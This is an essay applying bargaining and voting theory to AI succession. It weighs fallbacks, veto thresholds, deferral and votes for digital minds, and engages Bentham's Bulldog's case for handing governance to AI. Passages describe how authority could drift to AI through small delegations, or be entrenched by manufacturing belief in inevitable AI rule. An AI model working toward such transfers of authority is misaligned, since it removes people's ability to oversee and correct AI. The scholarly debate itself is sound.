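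A proposer who wanted 0 could use the same repairs to bring AI authority down to 0, so the model has no built-in bias toward AI. But it assumes the proposer never changes, while real proposers often lose their position through elections or competition.

AI may also put unusual pressure on existing laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that within four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

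Callander and Martin distinguish this kind of decay, which harms everyone, from drift, which helps some people at others' expense. When cars began killing thousands of children in American cities, everybody agreed that the traffic laws had to change, and the new laws favoured drivers over pedestrians. When inflation eroded the minimum wage, employers gained what workers lost, so the two sides couldn't agree to restore it. A gradual loss of human authority could involve both decay and drift. If the status quo drifted from 10 to 20 without a vote, the group at 70 would be pleased and could veto an attempt to reverse the change.

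*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a slow loss of control would at least give people time to respond. But Callander and Martin find that when one side learns about decay before the other, the two may fail to agree on repairs. They then respond quickly to a sudden crisis but let a slow one grow.

### Changing the fallback before the talks

Parties can also change the fallback on purpose. In *Only an Agenda Setter?* (2000), the political scientist Susanne Schmidt found that the European Commission did this to EU governments. Schmidt argues that the Commission's power to propose laws explains only part of its influence. The Commission also enforces the EU treaties, and it can use that role to make a failure to agree worse for those governments.

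*Die Einflussmöglichkeiten der Europäischen Kommission auf die europäische Politik* (Schmidt 2001), a revised German version of the study, describes how this worked for electricity. The Commission wanted to open national markets to competition, but France preferred its monopoly and could in practice block a new law. In 1991 the Commission began legal proceedings against ten countries over their monopolies on importing and exporting electricity and gas. In 1994 it took the five remaining countries, including France, to the European Court of Justice.

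These cases would have changed little by themselves. But if the Court started to break up monopolies case by case, governments would face years of legal uncertainty and might have no say in the result. France stopped opposing the law and proposed a version that suited its system better, and the governments reached a compromise in 1996. Schmidt calls this choosing the lesser evil. In 1997 the Court ruled in favour of the governments after all, and Schmidt thinks they would probably have conceded less if they had foreseen the ruling.

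Something similar happened with road haulage. Countries with 48 votes originally opposed opening the market, and countries with only 28 supported it. The governments agreed to open it after the Court condemned their failure to act and so raised the prospect that judges would open it at once. Because this threat came from the treaties, governments could remove it only unanimously, so a single country that liked the new fallback could block its removal.

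In the example with three groups, controlling the fallback is worth more than controlling the proposal. Under unanimity, if the group at 70 writes the proposal and the fallback is 0, the outcome is only 20. If its opponents write the proposal but the fallback is 90, the outcome is at least 50.

It could raise the fallback before talks began by letting AI run its power grid, army and tax system, which would make taking those decisions back slow and dangerous. It could also persuade the others that AI rule was coming anyway. If they believed this, they would accept more AI authority whether or not it was true, as the governments did with the Court. The belief that humans will inevitably be sidelined, which Dean Ball described as a silent consensus in the AI industry, could have this effect even if nobody spread it for that purpose.

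People who want humans to stay in charge can instead try to lower the fallback. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles Amodei proposes for AI legislation, including a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. If Congress passed such a law, American companies would have to obey it even if an international negotiation failed.

### What would have to be in force

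A human-led world would be the reversion point only if limits on AI applied before the parties began to negotiate over succession and stayed in force if they failed to agree. The limits would also have to bind every developer capable of building a system that could take over. An American law alone would not be enough if Chinese companies were only 6 to 12 months behind. MIRI's draft treaty would come closer, because its ban would continue until both the United States and China agreed to lift it, but it isn't in force. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban but does not impose one.

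Limits on how capable AI may become would not be enough either, because governments and companies could give more and more decisions to existing systems. Rules would have to reserve some decisions for people, and people would need a practical way to take back the others. For example, governments might have to keep trained staff and working alternatives so that hospitals could run without AI, even when these cost more than relying on AI.

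The rules would also have to keep up with technology without a new deal each time. If researchers learned to train the same system with a third of the computing power, the legal limit could fall by two-thirds automatically unless the parties voted to keep it. A proposer could no longer demand more authority for AI in return for updating the limit. Officials could stay in office until the parties agreed on a successor, so no government could stop the rules from working by refusing to fill a post.

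But the parties would have to negotiate these rules while the race was still the fallback. If that fallback is at 90, the group at 70 will reject anything below 50, including a treaty that makes human rule the default. It might change its mind if the race also threatened a catastrophe that it feared as much as everyone else did. Suppose every group considers this danger as bad as being 30 points further from its ideal point. The group at 70 would then accept anything from 20 upwards, and if the danger counted for 50 points, it would accept even a fully human-led world. Advocates of human rule may therefore have more success persuading this group that the race is dangerous than persuading it that humans should rule.

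## Whether deferring the decision favours humanity

Someone who wants AI to rule could object that waiting isn't a neutral compromise, because humans stay in power for as long as the question is open. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Deferral needs an interim arrangement.
2. In that arrangement, humans rule.
3. Ending it needs agreement among parties who are all human.
4. Blocking a change is therefore easier than making one.
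5. So deferral favours human rule, whatever the merits of a successor.

Somebody has to govern while a decision on AI succession is deferred, so deferring it is also a choice about who governs in the meantime. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), the political scientist Douglas Rae quotes a remark by Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom that "government inaction is as much a choice of policy as government action".

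It is less certain that humans would govern, since competition could transfer authority to AI without a vote. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that competition can produce a future almost nobody would have chosen, and that agriculture arose this way. Assadi finds it hard to see what else could prevent such a future besides a world government, strong coordination between countries, or technology that gives defenders a large advantage over attackers. The rest of the argument applies only if one of these, or something similar, keeps humans in charge during the deferral.

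### Votes for digital minds

No AI system can vote in a national election or at the United Nations, so only humans would be parties to a decision on succession. They could still choose AI rule. If some AI systems were digital minds, meaning software with its own experiences or interests, the decision would affect them, but they would have no say in it.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), presents economic and political rights for digital minds as an extension of the liberal tradition. He also considers these rights one of the more promising routes to AI rule, because digital minds could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions.

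Suppose a world referendum on AI rule needs a two-thirds majority. Eight billion people vote and 40% are in favour, so the proposal fails. If 6.4 billion digital minds also voted, all in favour, it would pass by 9.6 billion votes to 4.8 billion. A company might create that many voters by copying one program, and if all the copies voted alike, the company that trained the program could decide the result. Giving digital minds a fixed share of the votes would prevent this, but whoever set the share would then have much of the power.

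Another option is a human trustee who votes on behalf of digital minds, as a guardian acts for a child. The trustee would need to know what is good for them, and humans would still choose the trustee. If the fallback is human rule, a veto would let the trustee block changes that made digital minds worse off, but not end human rule. To end it, the trustee would need votes that counted towards a majority, or a veto over extending a deferral that would otherwise expire.

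All of these reforms would need the consent of present human voters. People who opposed AI rule would have good reason to refuse, particularly if they agreed with Bentham's Bulldog about where votes for digital minds would lead. Deciding who may vote would then be much the same as deciding on succession, with the same fallback.

### How much the fallback is worth

An all-human electorate doesn't by itself make blocking easier than enacting. That depends on the voting rule. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two alternatives that has all of these properties:

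- It is anonymous, so it treats all voters alike.
- It is neutral, so if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- It is positively responsive, so extra support never hurts an alternative and always breaks a tie in its favour.

Suppose 100 delegates choose between human rule and AI rule. Because the voting rule is anonymous, only the number of votes on each side matters. If the vote is 50 to 50 and every delegate switches sides, it is still 50 to 50, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to switch, and only a tie can satisfy both conditions. If one delegate then moves to AI rule, AI rule must win by 51 to 49, and it must also win with any larger number. By neutrality, human rule also wins whenever it has 51 votes or more, so the voting rule is simple majority rule.

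A two-thirds rule favours the fallback, so it isn't neutral. Munger and Vanberg's *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* (2021) shows this with five voters, where a change needs four votes. If human rule is the fallback and three voters prefer AI rule, humans stay in charge. They also stay in charge if all five voters switch sides, so that only two prefer AI rule.

The size of this advantage depends on the voting threshold, because the fallback decides the outcome only when neither side has enough votes to replace it.

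| Votes needed for a change | Number of delegates favouring AI rule for which the fallback decides |
|---|---|
| 51 | 50 |
| 67 | 34 to 66 |
| 90 | 11 to 89 |
| 100 | 1 to 99 |

Under simple majority rule, the fallback matters only in a tie. Under a two-thirds rule, it decides the outcome whenever between 34 and 66 delegates support AI rule. But if a successor is good enough to persuade 70 delegates, AI rule wins whichever fallback applies. The claim that deferral favours human rule whatever the successor's merits is therefore too strong, unless the vote must be unanimous or the delegates ignore those merits.

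### Rae, Tullock and the right to refuse

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the classic case for unanimity in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine many owners drilling into the same pool of oil, each imposing costs on the others. An owner has reason to want a collective limit on drilling, but the group might choose one that hurts that owner unless every owner must agree.

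Rae replied that nobody can have a general right to refuse. When people disagree and doing nothing is one of the options, some of them will get a result they rejected. A unanimity rule protects people from new policies but not from existing ones. In Rae's example, it lets someone keep a twenty-seventh fur coat instead of feeding another person's sick child. Requiring unanimity also blocks nearly every new policy in a large group. If each of 1,000 citizens had an independent 1% chance of being harmed by a policy, the chance that it harmed nobody would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

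Buchanan and Tullock's answer to this was that the winners could pay the losers. If a factory's smoke does real damage, the residents can offer to pay for cleaner equipment, and everyone will agree to install it. Rae thought this analysis was mistaken. Even where such a deal works, the fallback determines who pays. Suppose the smoke does £150,000 of damage and the equipment costs £100,000. If the factory may smoke until everyone agrees otherwise, the residents have to pay at least £100,000, but if it may not, the factory has to buy the equipment itself. Similarly, if human rule is the fallback, the supporters of AI rule have to buy the consent of its opponents.

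Tullock defended consent in *Comment on Rae's “The Limits of Consensual Decision”* (1975). He noted that a market, where both sides must agree to each trade, is Pareto optimal if the trades don't affect outsiders. This means nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. He thought the effects on outsiders were usually trivial, so most markets come close to Pareto optimality. He also emphasised that modern welfare states mostly move money within the middle class and give relatively modest help to the poor.

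The point about markets is little help with AI succession, because a change of ruler affects everyone. The point about welfare states applies better, since taking away humanity's veto wouldn't ensure that digital minds benefited, just as taking away the coat owner's veto doesn't ensure that the sick child eats. Rae acknowledged that most of the faults he found in consensus also occur under other decision rules.

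Munger and Vanberg offer a more general defence. They distinguish the complaint that supermajority rules treat the alternatives unequally from the complaint that these rules give supporters of the status quo too much power over everyone else. They argue that anyone who calls the status quo illegitimate needs a way to measure legitimacy that doesn't depend on agreement. Buchanan doubted that one existed. In a discussion published by Liberty Fund (2013), the economist Peter Boettke reads Buchanan as treating the status quo purely as a starting point for analysis, with no moral weight.

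### When an advantage becomes a bias

When a jury must be unanimous to convict, the defendant has a large procedural advantage. Few people call this a bias, because they think convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. An advantage for human rule could have a similar justification.

In the earlier example of waiting, a good successor was worth 10, a bad one −20 and the fallback zero. A single decision-maker who had to choose at once should hand over power only if the chance of a good successor was above two-thirds. If a bad successor were worth −200 instead, the chance would have to be above 95%. Demanding strong evidence before an irreversible step isn't a bias towards the fallback when the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains.

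A voting threshold is a crude way to demand evidence. In an assembly of 100, every delegate might be 99% sure that an AI successor would be good, but 40 might vote against it because they expected to lose their own positions. A two-thirds rule would then keep humans in charge even though the evidence was strong. A bad successor could also win approval if 70 delegates voted for it carelessly.

Simple majority rule has a different weakness here. The losers of a vote for permanent AI succession would have no chance to win a later vote, so the majority would have less reason to treat them well.

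Deferring the decision can also work against human rule if AI rule would be permanent, because supporters of AI rule then need to win only once, however many votes are held. The table shows the chance that AI rule has passed after a given number of votes, assuming each vote is independent and has the same chance of success.

| Chance of passing each vote | After 10 votes | After 50 votes |
|---|---|---|
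| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99% |

Real votes wouldn't be independent, because many of the same people would vote each time and most would keep their opinions. Even so, a procedure that strongly favours human rule in any one vote might only postpone its end, so someone who wanted humans to rule forever would need more than deferral.

### Reasons to make human rule the fallback

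A common defence of deferral is that it keeps both options open. A human-led world can choose AI rule later, whereas AI rulers might never give power back. Bentham's Bulldog objects that the same reasoning could count against human rule. People have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and it isn't obvious that human rule that might pass to AI is less risky than AI rule that might pass to humans.

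This is a fair warning against assuming that human rule is always reversible. A dictator with an army of obedient AI systems could rule out AI succession as firmly as an AI ruler could rule out human rule. But if humans stayed in charge and remained open to AI succession, they could hand over power without AI's permission, while humans under AI rule would need the AI systems to give up power. Bentham's Bulldog accepts part of this point, and recommends that an early handover include a legal way for humans to take back control. As long as that worked, humans would still have final authority, so the handover would be closer to a trial than to succession.

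Another defence is that people have a right to refuse a new ruler. This is persuasive when they want to govern themselves, but not when they want to govern others. A village that refuses annexation by its neighbour is protecting its self-government, while a slave owner who refuses abolition is protecting power over other people. Humans who refused AI rule might be in the village's position, the slave owner's or both, depending on whether digital minds existed and how humans treated them.

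Every decision rule needs a fallback. Even simple majority rule needs a way to settle ties, so having a fallback doesn't by itself make deferral unfair. The question is which fallback people can justify to one another.

According to Munger and Vanberg, Buchanan and Tullock expected people to agree more easily on rules when they can't tell how the rules will affect them personally, because each person then has reason to choose rules that are fair in general. They also expected people to agree unanimously that many later decisions could go ahead without unanimity, since requiring it would be too burdensome. Their reasoning favours settling the procedure for AI succession early, before anyone knows what the successor would be like or who would gain from it. However, some groups can already guess. AI companies, for example, probably expect to do better under AI rule than people whose only asset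 is their vote.

### Would an AI-led world hand power back?

A preference for human rule might also come from familiarity. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They describe a survey in which two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with more reliable service, about 60% chose what they already had, and 6% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58% chose what they had, and 6% chose the more reliable service.

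The reversal test applies to a change in something measurable, such as average intelligence. Someone who thinks that more of it would be bad, and that less would not be good either, has to explain why the present amount is the best one nearby. Only a few of the possible amounts can be better than the amounts on either side of them, so it would be a coincidence if the present amount were one of those few.

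Under Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, someone who opposes raising AI authority from 10 to 20 on a scale should ask whether lowering it to 5 would be an improvement. But a fully human-led world is at 0, where AI authority can't be lowered. Bostrom and Ord also say that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wider range of values is more likely to contain the best one.

Another version of the test swaps the two worlds, which avoids the problem of the status quo being at the end of the scale. In this version, AI systems have governed well for 200 years, and somebody proposes that they return final authority to humans. Comparing a person's answers to this case and the actual one can help show what they care about.

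| In a human-led world | In an AI-led world | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human rule | Return power to humans | A preference for human rule |
| Keep human rule | Keep AI rule | A preference for whatever exists, which needs a further reason |
| Hand over to AI | Keep AI rule | A preference for AI rule |

Keeping whatever exists can be rational. Bostrom and Ord accept that the burden of switching may outweigh the benefits, as it might if the United States adopted the metric system, and that a change may risk large losses for small gains. A world that had run well for 200 years under humans or AI would have a record to judge, whereas its replacement would be untested. Someone who wanted to keep options open might instead favour human rule in both worlds, if humans could hand power back to AI more easily than AI systems would return it to them.

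Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test further challenges these answers. In their example, a poison in the water slightly damages everyone's brain, and people take a permanent gene therapy that restores their intelligence to its old level. Years later the poison disappears, which will leave people more intelligent than before. Almost nobody would want to add new poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would probably have been worth having even without the poison.

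Suppose a disease impairs human judgement for 50 years, and people give AI systems final authority to keep government from getting worse. When people recover, the AI systems would govern better than humans ever did. Anyone who would leave them in charge has some reason to favour AI rule today, even without the disease. Someone who would take authority back might still pass the test by saying that it matters who governs as well as how well they govern. The test can't rule out this answer, because Bostrom and Ord designed it for judgements about consequences and set aside questions of rights.

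Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof. The result of the test doesn't prove whether human or AI rule is better.

### The case for handing over

The public argument of November 2026 was mostly about whether anyone should want a handover. Five months earlier, Bentham's Bulldog had argued in detail for one, on the grounds that AI systems could be more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and fast enough for decisions that leave no time for human debate. Bentham's Bulldog favours a handover only to systems that have shown that they share people's broad aims, reason well about ethics, remain willing to change their minds, and have stable preferences. The systems would also have to be far more intelligent than people before they take most decisions, and have proved themselves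 on smaller tasks such as running a company.

No AI system has yet passed all these tests, so the essay's standards support waiting for now. The essay mainly discusses whether to hand over, not when. But it expresses concern about short-term efforts to prevent a handover, because they make one less likely ever to happen. This concern applies to measures that keep AI out of government decisions, but not to limits on profit-seeking AI systems that run private companies.

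The disagreement with supporters of deferral is largely about what humans would do after waiting. In the earlier arithmetic, waiting was worthwhile only if people were likely enough to accept a successor they had found to be good. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that they would, because people rarely give up meat or donate most of their income even when a moral argument convinces them. They might also ignore an AI system that told them to take wild animal suffering seriously, and they may be least willing to correct their most serious errors.

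For the same reason, Bentham's Bulldog rejects an arrangement in which AI gives advice and humans keep a veto, comparing it to letting a novice overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison works if everyone agrees on the aim and knows who is better at achieving it, as in chess, where winning is clearly defined and there is a long record of results. But people disagree about the aims of government, and a novice who wasn't sure which side Carlsen was playing for would have good reason to want a veto.

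The essay's reply to worries about disenfranchising humans relies heavily on how many digital minds there could be. It cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that they could outnumber humans by a quadrillion to one, though it warns readers not to take the figure too literally. It argues that if AI systems were more likely than people to protect these minds, a handover would benefit at least billions of beings for each human who lost a say. But most of those minds don't exist, and whether to create them is one of the decisions at stake. A human-led world that created few digital minds would have few to mistreat, though on some views of ethics it would also miss an enormous amount of possible happiness.

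The essay's proposed compromise may be easier to accept. Humans would control the solar system and a large share of resources, while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe. Since most people care much more about what happens near Earth, this division could win their consent without removing anybody's veto. People would still have to trust the AI systems to keep the bargain after those systems became far more powerful.

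A much older argument for concentrated power raises the same problem of trust. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock observe that giving all power to one ruler can seem perfectly rational when democratic decisions are costly, and even more so if something, such as regular elections, could guarantee that the ruler stayed benevolent. Elections could provide the same guarantee for an AI ruler, but humans would then still have final authority.

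### Could a deferral last forever?

Robin Hanson objects to long deferrals in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, where he argues that irreversible change is normal. Many small, local choices tend to push the same way, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Stopping this for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few dangers such as nuclear war, and Hanson thinks such coordination would deserve the name "world government".

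He also expects the waiting to change people. Those who grew up in a static world of moral debate might come to see it as the ideal society. If ending the debate required a strong consensus, any small group could veto ending it, and the deferral might last forever. Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, asks why people who could manage 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop.

Ord had tried to avoid such a heavy-handed system. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Ord guesses that the best route to safety is the minimum of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, similarly suggests holding back only the technologies that could cause a catastrophe and letting work on others, such as portable fusion reactors, continue. *For A Deep Reflection*, also by Bentham's Bulldog, argues that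 settling space without reflecting first would be worse, because past societies would have done terrible things that way and people today have little reason to think they are different.

These replies work better for a deferral of AI succession than for a pause in all irreversible change. People could keep inventing, migrating and arguing while a treaty reserved final authority for humans. But Hanson's point about small choices still applies if authority passes to AI through thousands of local decisions, such as a hospital letting AI choose its patients or a ministry letting AI write its budget. Preventing all of these decisions would require much closer supervision than banning one dangerous project, but allowing them could bring about the succession the deferral was meant to postpone.

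Whether a small group can prolong the deferral depends on the rule for ending it. If 100 delegates must agree unanimously, one of them can prolong it forever. If 51 are enough, no small group can, but a bare majority could make a permanent change that 49 delegates oppose. One compromise is a threshold that starts high and falls on a fixed schedule, for example from 90 votes in the first 20 years to 75 in the next 20 and 60 after that. Thirty determined opponents could then delay AI succession for 40 years but not prevent it. They would have a strong reason to try to change the schedule before then, so the threshold for amending it would matter as much as the schedule itself.
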